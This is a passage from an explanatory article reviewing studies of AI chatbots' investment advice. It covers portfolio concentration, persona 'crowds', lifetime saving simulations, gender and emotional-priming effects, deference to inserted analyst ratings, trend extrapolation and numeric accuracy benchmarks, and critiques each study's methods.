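When the investor asked for investments that would benefit society, ChatGPT recommended fewer American shares and chased trends less, but the actively invested portion rose by over 29% and fees went up. The portfolios also shifted towards utilities, apparently because of green energy. Their average rating for environmental and social performance didn't improve significantly.

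None of these prompts raised risk-adjusted returns. From July 2023 to January 2025, the original ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did about as well as the world fund on this measure, while Copilot's did worse. Technology shares rose strongly in that period, which favoured the concentration the researchers had warned about, so a technology slump would be a much harder test for these portfolios.

### A hundred investors with nearly the same list

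A user might try to get round a model's habits by asking for several points of view. Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* describes an experiment in which Steven Edwards used GPT-4o to create 100 imaginary investors with different philosophies, such as value, momentum and contrarian investing. He had each choose 50 American-listed shares, then made a portfolio of the 50 chosen most often.

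The idea comes from the "wisdom of crowds". If many people guess the weight of an ox, their average can be more accurate than most of the guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. This works only if their errors are reasonably independent. If a hundred people all copy the same guess, their average is just that guess.

Edwards's simulated investors varied much less. Of the 50 shares in their combined portfolio, 46 (92%) also appeared when he gave GPT-4o a single neutral prompt with no investor persona. A sample of 25 personas reproduced about 88% of the portfolio.

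The method somewhat exaggerates how similar the personas were. Their individual lists varied, naming 1,059 different shares in total, but an unusual choice by one investor could not reach the final 50. Still, the shares on which the personas agreed were mostly the ones GPT-4o would have named anyway. A user who is recommended Nvidia by a chatbot acting as a "value investor", and then again by the same chatbot acting as a "growth investor", hasn't really received a second opinion.

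Weighted by company size, the combined portfolio returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. After adjusting for six standard factors, including size and momentum, Edwards still found an abnormal return of about 10% a year. GPT-4o couldn't have known these results because its training data ended in October 2023.

This is a better result than the one from Carlin and colleagues, and it is hard to dismiss as simple momentum. Edwards thinks the most likely explanation is that the portfolio held many large technology companies while the AI boom was raising their prices, an effect the six factors may not fully capture. He also leaves open the possibility that the model's training data contained useful information about future returns. One boom is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. Edwards, not GPT-4o, also chose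 to weight the shares by company size, which put more money into the largest companies.

### Fame or size?

Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main reason chatbots recommend the shares they do, and Edwards reaches a similar conclusion. If they are right, the portfolios are a clear case of popularity replacing analysis. But a sensible investor with no interest in the news could also end up holding Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, because these companies make up a large part of any index weighted by size.

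*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on a wide range of investment scenarios, collecting 567,000 samples, and counted which products they recommended. Every model had Microsoft among its top three shares by amount invested. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of all the money it allocated to shares into Apple. Four kinds of prompt meant to reduce the bias, including an instruction to treat every group fairly, had almost no effect on average.

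The study measures concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product receives the same amount and close to 1 when one product receives nearly everything. The average for shares was 0.95, but some of that concentration may reflect company size, because company values are also very unequal. If 10 of the 100 companies in a market account for 90% of its value, a fund that weights companies by value has a Gini index of 0.80. The study's main analysis doesn't compare the recommendations with company values or with a count of news articles, so it doesn't show whether the models favoured famous companies more than their size would explain.

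Edwards's evidence has the same weakness. All 50 of his shares were in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, so membership indicates size as much as fame.

Winder and colleagues make a better comparison, because their world fund already gives large companies more weight. The chatbots put 93% of their share investments into American companies, while the fund had 59%, so size alone can't explain the difference. Heavier media coverage of American companies in English could explain it, but so could an assumption that the user was American.

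Carlin and colleagues found that the companies in the chatbots' portfolios had an average of 156,800 news articles each, 9.5 times the average of 16,500 for companies in Compustat, a large database of company accounts. But the recommended companies were also about 15 times as large, with an average market value of $289.3 billion against $18.9 billion. (Altiorem's summary gives both market values in millions, which must be a slip.) Relative to their size, the recommended companies had less coverage than the average company, with about 540 articles per billion dollars of market value against about 870.

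These averages are compatible with the attention explanation, since coverage may not rise in step with size, but they don't support it over size. The stronger evidence comes from regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic of a company contributes to the result. According to Altiorem's summary, these confirmed that a company's ability to attract news coverage was a major driver of the recommendations. That would be good evidence if the regressions compared companies of similar size, but neither the abstract nor the summary makes clear whether they did.

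The large Nvidia holding also does not necessarily reflect a preference for Nvidia in particular. In late 2025, Nvidia was about 8% of the S&P 500, and the 20 largest companies together made up roughly half. An investor who bought only those 20 companies, in proportion to their size, would have had about 16% in Nvidia, not far below ChatGPT's 18–20%. Most of the gap between 8% and 18–20% could therefore come from choosing a short list of very large companies.

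A cleaner test would compare companies of equal value and similar prospects that differ greatly in coverage. Without such a test, the audits show only that chatbots favour companies that are both large and famous. The concentration matters to a household worried about losing money, regardless of its cause.

### Advice for a whole lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice*, the most favourable audit and one of the most recent, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if people followed a chatbot's advice on saving and investing throughout their lives. They judged the results against life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread their spending over a lifetime. Broadly, it implies that people should build up savings while working, keep some money for emergencies, own a diversified set of shares, and hold fewer shares later in life. Young people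 can take more risk because most of their wealth is future wages, which are usually steadier than the stock market.

The researchers had 1,000 American adults write the questions and kept those from 952 of them. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The questions were short and informal, as real ones tend to be.

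The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives year by year from age 22. In one example, a simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. The program selected a question from a real person in similar circumstances who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and replaced that person's figures with the simulated ones. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic saving of perhaps 15–25% of pay, and cheap, broad index funds. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, converted this advice into amounts: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for diversified share funds. The simulation then applied a random pay change and random market returns, and repeated the process at age 27 with the new income and a new question.

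Simulated people who followed the advice every year ended up closer to the theory than the survey respondents did. A third of respondents owned no shares, and shares made up about 30% of respondents' savings on average. In the simulation, almost everyone owned shares, and the proportion of savings held in shares averaged around 65%, declining after about age 45. More than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, while virtually all of the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar results.

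There was also very little stock picking. By retirement, about 35% of the simulated people held some individual shares, but these holdings averaged only 2–3% of their wealth. This contrasts sharply with the portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected, probably in large part because the questions were different. An index fund is a natural answer to "How should I split my savings between stocks and safer options?" but not a possible answer to "Which stocks will beat the market?" Repeating the consensus is also safer when advising on saving than when picking shares.

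Better models may also be part of the explanation. Winder and colleagues' investor didn't ask to beat the market either, yet the 2023 and 2024 models still recommended many individual shares. Sending the same prompt to a 2026 model would help show how much the models have improved and how much depends on the question.

### Where the lifetime advice falls short

GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. In 31% of cases, it recommended a saving rate that was a multiple of 10%. Over 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of savings, in line with the popular "4% rule". Almost nobody in the researchers' economic model withdrew so little, so someone who follows the chatbot's advice may live more frugally in old age than they need to.

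The advice also encouraged people to build emergency savings but then made poor use of them. When a simulated person lost their job, their income fell by roughly half, and the recommended spending fell by about the same proportion, even if they had plenty of money in the bank. In the economic model, their spending barely fell because they drew on their savings.

GPT-5.2 rarely told people to rebalance, which means selling some of what has risen to restore the intended mix. Suppose someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 50%. Shares now make up 69% of the portfolio instead of 60%, so it is riskier than the person planned. The chatbot mostly advised on where to put new savings and left the existing ones alone. A prompt that gave the person's full finances and mentioned life-cycle planning led to fewer rules of thumb and steadier spending, but it didn't fix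 the lack of rebalancing advice.

The study measures the effect of following the advice, but real people ignore recommendations, change their minds and sell in a panic. A single round of advice, applied to the respondents' actual finances, raised the proportion who owned shares by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The larger gains depend on people following the advice for decades. The simulation also leaves out housing and insurance, which can matter more to a household than its mix of funds.

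The benchmark may also favor the chatbot. Many textbooks and personal finance articles make the same broad recommendations as life-cycle theory, so a model could match the theory by repeating advice from its training data, without being able to value a company.

### Does the advice fit the person?

Financial advice should depend on the client's circumstances, but a chatbot can mention all of them without taking them into account. Ross and Lo investigated this with their 1,000 invented clients, whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict each recommended portfolio from the client's characteristics, and checked which characteristics the predictions relied on.

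For most of the OpenAI models tested, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight. Clients who called themselves aggressive got shares, and those who called themselves conservative got bonds. Age and the time until they needed the money mattered much less, and income hardly mattered at all. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, relied on a wider range of facts. Relying heavily on stated tolerance is a concern because a description such as "aggressive" is easy to give and may be wrong. A 60-year-old who feels bold after a good year in the market, but needs the money in two years, should not have a portfolio full of shares.

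Newer models seem to give more weight to a client's time horizon. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 client profiles and had them choose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. All three relied mainly on risk tolerance and time horizon. They agreed on 75.3% of the clients, so for about one client in four the recommendation depended on the chatbot. Claude tended to choose the 60% portfolio, while GPT and Gemini chose the 30% one about half the time.

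The same chatbot can also give the same person different advice at different times, which a user who asks only once won't notice. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 identical prompts five times, the percentage it recommended holding in shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation).

Differences between groups of users were smaller but more systematic. In the lifetime simulation, questions written by women led to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than questions written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. To find out why, the researchers took questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The combined gap in diversified shares was 1.5 percentage points in a single year. About two-thirds of it came from differences in what men and women wrote, with men more often mentioning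 stocks and investment strategies and women more often mentioning debt and safe accounts. The remaining third came from the added label alone.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found no significant effect of gender, which it signalled through the client's name. This is compatible with Choukhmane and colleagues' experiment, in which the label moved the recommendation by about half a percentage point. A difference that small is unlikely to show up when a chatbot has to choose between 30%, 60% and 90%.

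## Experiments that hold the fundamentals fixed and change something else

Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a woman" to a question about savings while keeping the financial details the same. Other researchers have used similar designs to find out what else can change a model's answer. The simplest way to be sure that the financial facts stay the same is to avoid using real companies.

### A share with known odds

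In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models play an investment game adapted from an experiment on people. In each round, a model chooses between a bond, which always pays $3, and a share, which either pays $10 or loses $10. Before the first round, a computer makes the share "good" or "bad" with equal probability, and it stays that way for six rounds. A good share pays $10 in 75% of rounds and a bad one in 25%. The models see the share's result after every round, whichever asset they chose, so they can gradually learn which type it is. The instructions include these odds.

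The game has a best choice in every round. If p is the chance that the share is good, the share pays $10 with probability 0.25 + 0.5p and loses $10 otherwise, so its average payoff is

10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

This exceeds the bond's $3 only if p is above 80%. That is the threshold for a risk-neutral player, one who cares only about the average payoff. A cautious player would want better odds.

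A good share is three times as likely as a bad one to pay $10, so each high payoff multiplies the odds that the share is good by three, and each low payoff divides them by three. One high payoff turns even odds into 3 to 1, or 75%, which is still too low. A second makes them 9 to 1, or 90%.

| High payoffs minus low payoffs so far | Chance that the share is good | Share's average payoff | Better choice |
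|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | −$2.50 | Bond |
| 0 | 50% | $0 | Bond |
| 1 | 75% | $2.50 | Bond |
| 2 | 90% | $4.00 | Share |

A player who followed this rule would never buy the share in the first two rounds and would buy it in about 21% of rounds overall. The models bought it in 46% of rounds.

### Cheerful pictures

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and asked what past events or memories it brought to mind. The 691 pictures ranged from a marriage proposal to a murder scene, and ten volunteers had rated each one from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). Zheng told the model that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment. After the choice, the model saw the share's payoff and estimated the probability that the share was good. Each of the eight models played 100 games, for a total of 4,800 choices.

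The models bought the share in just under 40% of rounds after the most negative pictures and in about 52% after the most positive. With other influences taken into account, each step up a ten-level scale of cheerfulness raised purchases by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the paper's headline figure of 16.8 points, but the top level is only nine steps above the bottom, which would give about 15. The effect per step was almost as large for pictures of sport (1.9 points) as for pictures of financial markets (2.2).

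The pictures hardly changed the probability estimates. A one-step increase in cheerfulness moved them by about 0.03 percentage points, and they averaged 49%, against a correct average of 50%. A user who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the pictures had no influence.

Newer models did much better. The method that gives an effect of 16.8 points for all eight models gives about 24 points for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but only about 3 for the three versions of GPT-5.4. Pictures mattered nearly three times as much when a model reported low confidence in its estimate. Zheng found similar results for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but both are small, old models, so these results don't show whether other companies' current models have improved as GPT has.

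### Why the estimate was right and the choice was wrong

The pictures explain only part of the models' poor choices. Even after the gloomiest pictures, the models bought the share almost twice as often as they should have. Their choices still departed widely from their own estimates when Zheng removed the pictures, called the assets "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", or told the models to base the choice only on the stated probability.

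The simplest explanation is that the models never worked out the 80% threshold. The prompt allowed only a one-word answer, "stock" or "bond", so they couldn't write out a calculation. Someone who buys whenever the share is more likely to be good than bad, and flips a coin at even odds, will buy in 50% of rounds, close to the models' 46%. An accurate estimate can therefore lead to a bad decision without any emotional influence, though the similarity doesn't prove that the models used this rule.

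The order of the questions may also help explain why the pictures affected choices more than estimates. The model made its choice soon after seeing the picture, but gave its estimate later, just after seeing a new payoff. When Zheng asked for the estimate directly after the picture, the picture shifted it slightly too. The estimates in the main experiment were therefore probably stable partly because they came later in the conversation.

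The text the model wrote about a picture seems to have mattered more than the picture itself. In one example, a picture of a joyful man beside a pile of money led the model to recall a strong period for Apple's shares, and it then bought the stock. When the same picture produced different recollections, the more cheerful ones tended to come before a purchase. This held for positive pictures, but the link for negative ones was too weak to be significant. Zheng interprets this to mean that a picture brings up related material, which then influences how the model turns its estimate into a choice.

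The same thing could plausibly happen in an ordinary chat if a user described a wonderful holiday and then asked whether to buy Brindle. Zheng's results suggest that an older model could be more likely to recommend the share after hearing about the holiday. But judging a company from its accounts and price is very different from playing a game with stated odds, and the experiment didn't include any questions about companies.

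### Training on good news or bad

To test whether the tone of training text affects a model's choices, Zheng also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini, training them further on a smaller set of examples. One copy was trained on 5,287 positive financial news stories and another on 4,713 negative ones. GPT had invented the stories, modeled on real news from 2023, so the copies could not learn useful facts about the market from them.

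In the same game, the copy trained on good news bought the share in 59% of rounds and the copy trained on bad news in 34%. Zheng then repeated the experiment with about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews bought the share in 51% of rounds and the copy trained on negative reviews in 42%. Restaurant reviews contain no information about the odds in an investment game, so this is strong evidence that tone alone can affect a model's choices. One flaw is that the two financial copies differed in more than tone, because Zheng trained the bad-news copy for more passes through its text to make up for the smaller number of stories.

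The training also affected how the copies rated real news. Zheng gave them headlines from 2024 about S&P 500 companies and asked whether each was good, bad or uncertain for the share price. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the copy trained on good financial news averaged 0.20 and the copy trained on bad news averaged −0.41. The restaurant copies averaged −0.08 and −0.33.

The correlation between the two financial copies' scores was only 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Training had therefore done more than make one copy more negative about everything, which would have left both ranking the companies in the same order. The copies disagreed more often about long, hard-to-read headlines and less often about headlines with many figures. Clear numbers seem to reduce the effect of tone on the reading, which is a good reason to give a chatbot Brindle's accounts instead of a description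 of them.

The different rankings led to different trades. Zheng simulated a daily strategy that bought the highest-scored fifth of the companies and bet against the lowest-scored fifth. The two financial copies performed about equally until June 2024, and then the good-news copy fell well behind. The simulation left out trading costs, and a single year is weak evidence of which copy had the better judgement.

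These experiments support one part of the popularity explanation, namely that the tone of training text can affect a model's investment decisions. They don't test whether favourable articles about Apple make a model favour Apple over an equally good company. They also used an amount of text chosen to produce an effect, and every example in a set had the same tone, while a commercial model learns from an enormous mixture of praise and criticism.

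### Two companies with the same record

The amount of news about a company can also influence a model, even when the balance of good and bad news is the same. Mai and colleagues tested this with their 36 statements about two unnamed companies. One company had 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and the other had 8 positive and 4 negative. Because two-thirds of the statements about each company were positive, the researchers treated an even split of choices between the companies as the neutral result. They asked each model about 100 times which share it would buy, with the statements in a new random order each time.

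People recruited online chose the less-described company 40% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 21% of the time and GPT-5 9%, but GPT-5.2 chose it 43% of the time, which was not significantly below half. The small open models ranged from 30% for Qwen2.5-14B to 66% for Gemma 2 9B, so some of them did not prefer the company with more coverage.

An even split is a questionable benchmark. Sixteen good reports out of 24 are slightly stronger evidence of a good company than 8 out of 12, because a small sample is more likely to look good by chance. A buyer who has to pick one company may reasonably choose the one with 24 reports every time. GPT-5's 9% therefore shows a consistent preference, but that preference may be slight and reasonable.

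Mai and colleagues' control tests partly answer this objection. In one, they made the much-discussed company's record slightly worse, with 14 positive and 8 negative statements (64% positive), and left the other at 8 and 4 (67%). GPT-4o still chose the company with the better record only 35% of the time. In another, the two companies had about the same number of statements, but one had a clearly worse record, with 7 positive and 6 negative. GPT-4o chose the worse company 44% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing. So it seems to have responded more to the number of statements than to the proportion that were positive.

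GPT-5.2 looks better in these tests. When both companies had 12 statements and the same record, it chose the company that was less described in the main test 43% of the time, exactly as often as it had in that test, so doubling the other company's coverage had made no visible difference. When the records were unequal, it chose the worse company only 36% of the time. This improvement may not extend to other subjects. In an equivalent test about two groups of animals, GPT-5.2 chose a teammate from the less-described group 12% of the time, compared with 46% for people.

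Mai and colleagues catalogued the models' explanations and found that 22% of those from a small DeepSeek model imitated formal financial analysis. Llama 3 8B more often listed a company's good points, as if a longer list meant a better company. Telling models to reason step by step improved their investment choices only slightly. On average, models chose the less-described company 9 percentage points less often than people did, and written reasoning reduced that gap to 6 points.

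### A false rating in a genuine report

The statements in that experiment were short and had no source, but investors who give a chatbot something to read will often choose a professional report, which contains both evidence and the analyst's verdict. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested how far models follow that verdict. They collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies in nine sectors, each about 4,000 tokens long, with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish in the first sentence. The models read each report in three versions: with the real rating, with the first sentence removed, and with a false rating in its place. For example, the researchers changed the opening recommendation in a report on the software company Oracle from "hold" to "sell" and left the rest of the text the same. They prompted the models to give a logical analysis and their own rating.

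Without the first sentence, GPT-5 (version 5.1, according to the paper) gave the same rating as the analyst in 87.4% of cases. With the real rating included, agreement rose to 94.6%. Most of the agreement therefore came from the body of the report, which the analyst wrote to support the rating.

The false ratings are more informative. A false rating always differed from the analyst's real one, and without any rating GPT-5 differed from the analyst in only 12.6% of cases. It could therefore have matched the false rating by coincidence at most 12.6% of the time. In fact it gave the false rating in 33.5% of cases, so one sentence must have changed its answer in at least a fifth of the reports. The same comparison is possible for the other models:

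| Model | Differed from the analyst when no rating was given | Gave the false rating when one was inserted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 12.4% | 11.5% |

The paper says it tested 18 models but gives results for 19. These six include the models with the highest and lowest rates of following the false rating. Gemma 7B, a small model from 2024, showed no sign of following it. Size and general ability evidently don't guarantee independence, although GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.

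A professional analyst's rating is evidence, so following it is not always a mistake. A human reader who saw "sell" above a favourable report might suspect that the analyst knew something more. But the model was asked for an independent judgement, and the user cannot tell that its answer came from the first sentence. If a report on Brindle made a good case for 6% growth under the heading "sell", a model that answered "bearish" would be repeating the heading and would have to find its reasons somewhere other than in that case.

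### Does removing opinions help?

Hu and Zhao propose two remedies. The first deletes every sentence containing a word from a standard list of strongly opinionated words before the model reads the report. This is easy, but it also deletes any facts in those sentences. The second uses preference training to favour answers that ignore the analyst's opinion over answers that follow it. To produce the preferred answers, the researchers gave a model the rating that the share's later return had justified and asked for reasoning that led to it. The training therefore rewards explanations worked backwards from a known result, which is a questionable way to teach independent analysis.

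They judged the remedies by whether the models' ratings matched the shares' market-adjusted performance over the next 60 trading days. The best-performing 30% of shares each year counted as bullish, the worst 30% as bearish and the middle 40% as neutral. The analysts were right 33.1% of the time. With the opinionated sentences deleted, GPT-5 scored 34.2%, GPT-4 35.9%, and the best model, Yi-1.5-9B, 37.7%. The best retrained model, Qwen3-8B, reached 38.2%.

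Hu and Zhao correctly conclude that some models outperformed the analysts, but this means little. Answering "neutral" to every report would have scored 40%, more than any model achieved even after the remedies. The analysts were also easy to beat. They rated 72% of the companies bullish and almost none bearish, and random ratings in those proportions would be right about 33% of the time. A model could improve on that without any insight by answering "neutral" more often, and deleting enthusiastic sentences could well have this effect.

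The experiment is therefore good evidence that models follow stated opinions, but it only weakly supports the claim that removing those opinions makes them better analysts. A practical lesson for users is to give a chatbot the company's accounts and ask for a valuation before showing it anyone's rating.

### Equal arguments, unequal answers

*Your AI, Not Your View* tested which way models lean when the arguments for buying and selling a stock are balanced. The researchers chose 427 well-known companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each company's stock. Every argument for buying predicted a 5% rise in the price, and every argument for selling a 5% fall. Six other models then had to answer "buy" or "sell" ten times for each stock, with the arguments in a different order each time.

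An unbiased model would buy about half the time. For technology companies, DeepSeek-V3 answered "buy" in 96% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 76% and GPT-4.1 in about 57%. For makers of everyday goods such as food and soap, the figures were about 83%, 64% and 39%. (These percentages are converted from the paper's score, which is buys minus sells, divided by their total. DeepSeek-V3's score of 0.92 is equivalent to 96% buys.) All six models had a statistically significant gap between their most and least favoured sectors, and five of the six chose "buy" more often than "sell" in every sector.

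The forced choice exaggerates such leanings. A model that leans only slightly toward buying a technology company will answer "buy" nearly every time, although it might have answered "the arguments are about equal" if the prompt had allowed it. Two arguments can also make equal predictions without being equally persuasive. Gemini may have written a better case for buying a chip designer than for buying a soap maker, perhaps because its training data contained more such cases. The score would then partly measure the quality of the arguments, not just the leanings of the model that judged them.

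The researchers next strengthened the evidence against the sector that each model favoured most. For example, they gave three arguments for selling and two for buying, or raised the predicted fall from 5% to 10% while leaving the predicted rise at 5%. Models often still favoured buying even as the opposing evidence grew. This is a more serious failure than favouring one side when the arguments are equal, because the stated evidence no longer supported the answer. It also seems to conflict with Hu and Zhao's finding that a single sentence can change a model's rating. However, their sentence gave a false rating from an apparent expert on a company about which the model might have had no strong preference, whereas these arguments challenged a preference that the model had already shown. Both results are consistent with a model that gives stated evidence too little weight compared with opinions,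 whether from the document or from its training.

### A trend in bare numbers

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether numbers, which carry no obvious opinion, are safer to give a language model than arguments. They used data from 1,283 online contests in which people had ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do in the following week. They gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weekly returns of each share, without names, and asked for the same ranking.

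GPT-4o extrapolated recent rises and falls, giving the most weight to the latest weeks, as the people in the contests had done. But in the short term, shares that had just risen tended to do worse than those that had just fallen, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed.

GPT-4o still extrapolated when Chen and colleagues showed it price charts instead of a table, and when they relabelled the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow. It even extrapolated from invented series in which a rise tended to precede a fall. A good analyst would treat these cases differently, because a company's cash flow growth and last week's change in its share price have different causes. GPT-4o seems to have responded to the shape of the series, whatever the numbers stood for.

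In a separate test, the researchers took 500 shares at random dates between 1926 and 2023 and gave GPT-4o the previous ten years of monthly returns for each. It forecast an average return of 2.0% for the next month. The average in the historical data was 1.38%, and the actual average for the next month was 1.12%. Over a year, 2.0% a month compounds to about 27% and 1.12% to about 14%, so an investor who relied on the forecasts would expect nearly twice the gain. The researchers also asked GPT-4o for a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, but its ranges did so only about 69% of the time. Ranges taken directly from the historical returns would have done so 78% of the time.

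The type of chart also affected GPT-4o's forecasts, which were more optimistic when the model was given a chart of a share's past returns than when it was given the same history as prices. The two charts contain the same information, so a sound forecast would not depend on which one the user uploaded.

Better prompts reduced the extrapolation but did not remove it. In one method, GPT-4o first considered the findings of a well-known study of investors' mistaken expectations and then rewrote its own instructions, which cut the extrapolation by about 30%. Simpler prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning or warned about bias, were less effective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar patterns when forecasting the whole American market. All three models were old by the end of 2026, and the study gave them no tool for statistical analysis, which would probably help a current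 model with this kind of task.

### Do models follow trends or bet against them?

In the balanced-argument study, most models preferred contrarian arguments to momentum ones. GPT-4o favoured momentum when it was given only numbers, and the portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected from chatbots also leaned towards recent winners. The three tasks were different, so these findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

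In the argument test, the researchers named a company and supplied the arguments for both sides, so the model only had to judge which was better. The contrarian argument has a natural advantage here because it usually explains why a price has fallen too far, which sounds like valuation, whereas a momentum argument may have little support beyond the rise in price. Books and articles on investing also praise patience and warn against chasing trends, so a model could favour the contrarian argument because it resembles respected advice. If so, the model prefers a type of argument, and that preference might not carry over to a task that supplies no arguments.

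A chatbot asked for shares that will beat the market has to produce names from thousands of possibilities, and large, famous companies come up most readily. Many of them are large and famous partly because their prices have risen a great deal. A portfolio of these companies will lean towards momentum even if the model didn't use past returns to choose them, so the audits don't show that chatbots choose shares because they have risen.

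Fame can't explain Chen and colleagues' result, because their shares had no names. The model was given only a row of numbers, and continuing a recent pattern is an easy way to complete it. The same tendency could add to the momentum in a recommended portfolio if a chatbot looks up recent prices before answering. The time period may matter too, since the shares that rose most last week are often not the ones that rose most last year. The studies also used different models.

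The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that the models have no fixed investment style. They may favour contrarian reasoning when the prompt spells it out, continue a trend when they see only returns, and name successful companies when they have to choose from memory. One way to check would be to ask a single current model about the same set of companies in all three ways. Adding the price history to the written arguments would be especially useful. If the model then switched from the contrarian case to the momentum case, the price history would have influenced it more than the written argument. If it didn't switch, its preference for contrarian reasoning would look more robust, and the momentum in chatbots' portfolios would more probably be a side effect of choosing famous companies.

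## Tests with known answers: invented figures, wrong sums and misapplied methods

Anyone can look up Brindle's earnings for last year in its accounts, even if analysts disagree about its future growth. Researchers can therefore mark a model's figures and sums right or wrong without deciding whether a share is worth buying. Scores on such tests have risen a great deal since 2023, and the typical mistake has changed. The best current models rarely misread a number, but they still sometimes mistake what it refers to or use it in the wrong calculation.

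FinanceBench is a set of questions about American companies' filings. Chen and Qu (2026), in *InvestPhilBench*, report that in 2023 GPT-4 Turbo answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the questions, even with a system that searched the filings for relevant passages. It got 11% right from memory alone. It did much better when given the exact page containing the answer, so a large part of the problem was finding the page.

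### Hiding a figure in an annual report

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, avoided the search problem by giving models everything they needed. They took sentences from the section of an annual report in which managers discuss the year's results, hid one figure, and asked the model to restore it. The model received the section's tables, the sentences before and after the gap, and a hint about whether the answer was, for example, a percentage or an amount. The company's own figure was the correct answer. The main set has 2,406 hidden figures from 453 companies in the S&P 500.

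The questions have four levels of difficulty, which Brindle's accounts can illustrate:

- Lookup: "Brindle earned $2.50 a share" requires finding one cell in a table.
- Comparison: "Earnings rose by 4%" requires the same item from two years.
- Two items: "Brindle reinvested 40% of its earnings" requires dividing one item by another.
- Several steps: the answer requires three or more items, or a chain of calculations.

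Financial experts sorted a smaller set of 300 figures into these levels. The table gives the percentage each model restored correctly, and the last column gives its score on the main set.

| Model | Lookup (212 figures) | Comparison (58) | Two items (22) | Several steps (8) | Main set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 75.0 | 91.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 37.5 | 95.6 |
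| GPT-4.1 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 37.5 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 37.0 |

The two open models at the bottom did far worse once a question needed any calculation. The leading models held up until the hardest level, but that column covers only eight figures, so one answer changes a score by 12.5 points. The main set has just ten figures at that level. In that set, the models did the sorting themselves, and not every model's accuracy fell steadily across the easier levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 91.8% of lookups right and 96.3% of the two-item calculations.

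Models often got the scale of a figure wrong, such as by writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting this alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the main set from 37.0% to 57.7%. A reader would notice that a large company can't have earned $150, but confusing thousands with millions is easier to miss. The mistake then carries through every later sum that uses the figure.

Other errors came from plausible calculations that ignored part of the evidence. In one report, the researchers hid the amount a fund had paid for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the price. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a table that gave an 18.1% share of the debt as $7.2 million to work out a total debt of $39.7 million. It subtracted this from the price, took 90% of the remaining $22.4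 million, and got the correct answer of $20.2 million. This result was partly luck, because the debt is closer to $39.8 million. More careful rounding would have given $20.1 million, which the test would have marked wrong.

The main set probably makes the leading models look slightly too good. Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the model could work it out from the material supplied. This removed ambiguous questions, but probably also some of the hardest ones.

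### The right number for the wrong thing

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026, with 540 questions about 2,163 regulatory documents. One question asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. The group held 2,854,645 shares. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. A user who searched the filing for "256" would find it and might conclude that the answer was correct.

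The researchers therefore checked separately whether each number had the right digits and whether the model had described it correctly, including its owner, period and unit. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got the digits right in about 99% of the figures they gave, and the description right in 94% and 95% respectively. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the digits right in 95% and the description right in 85%.

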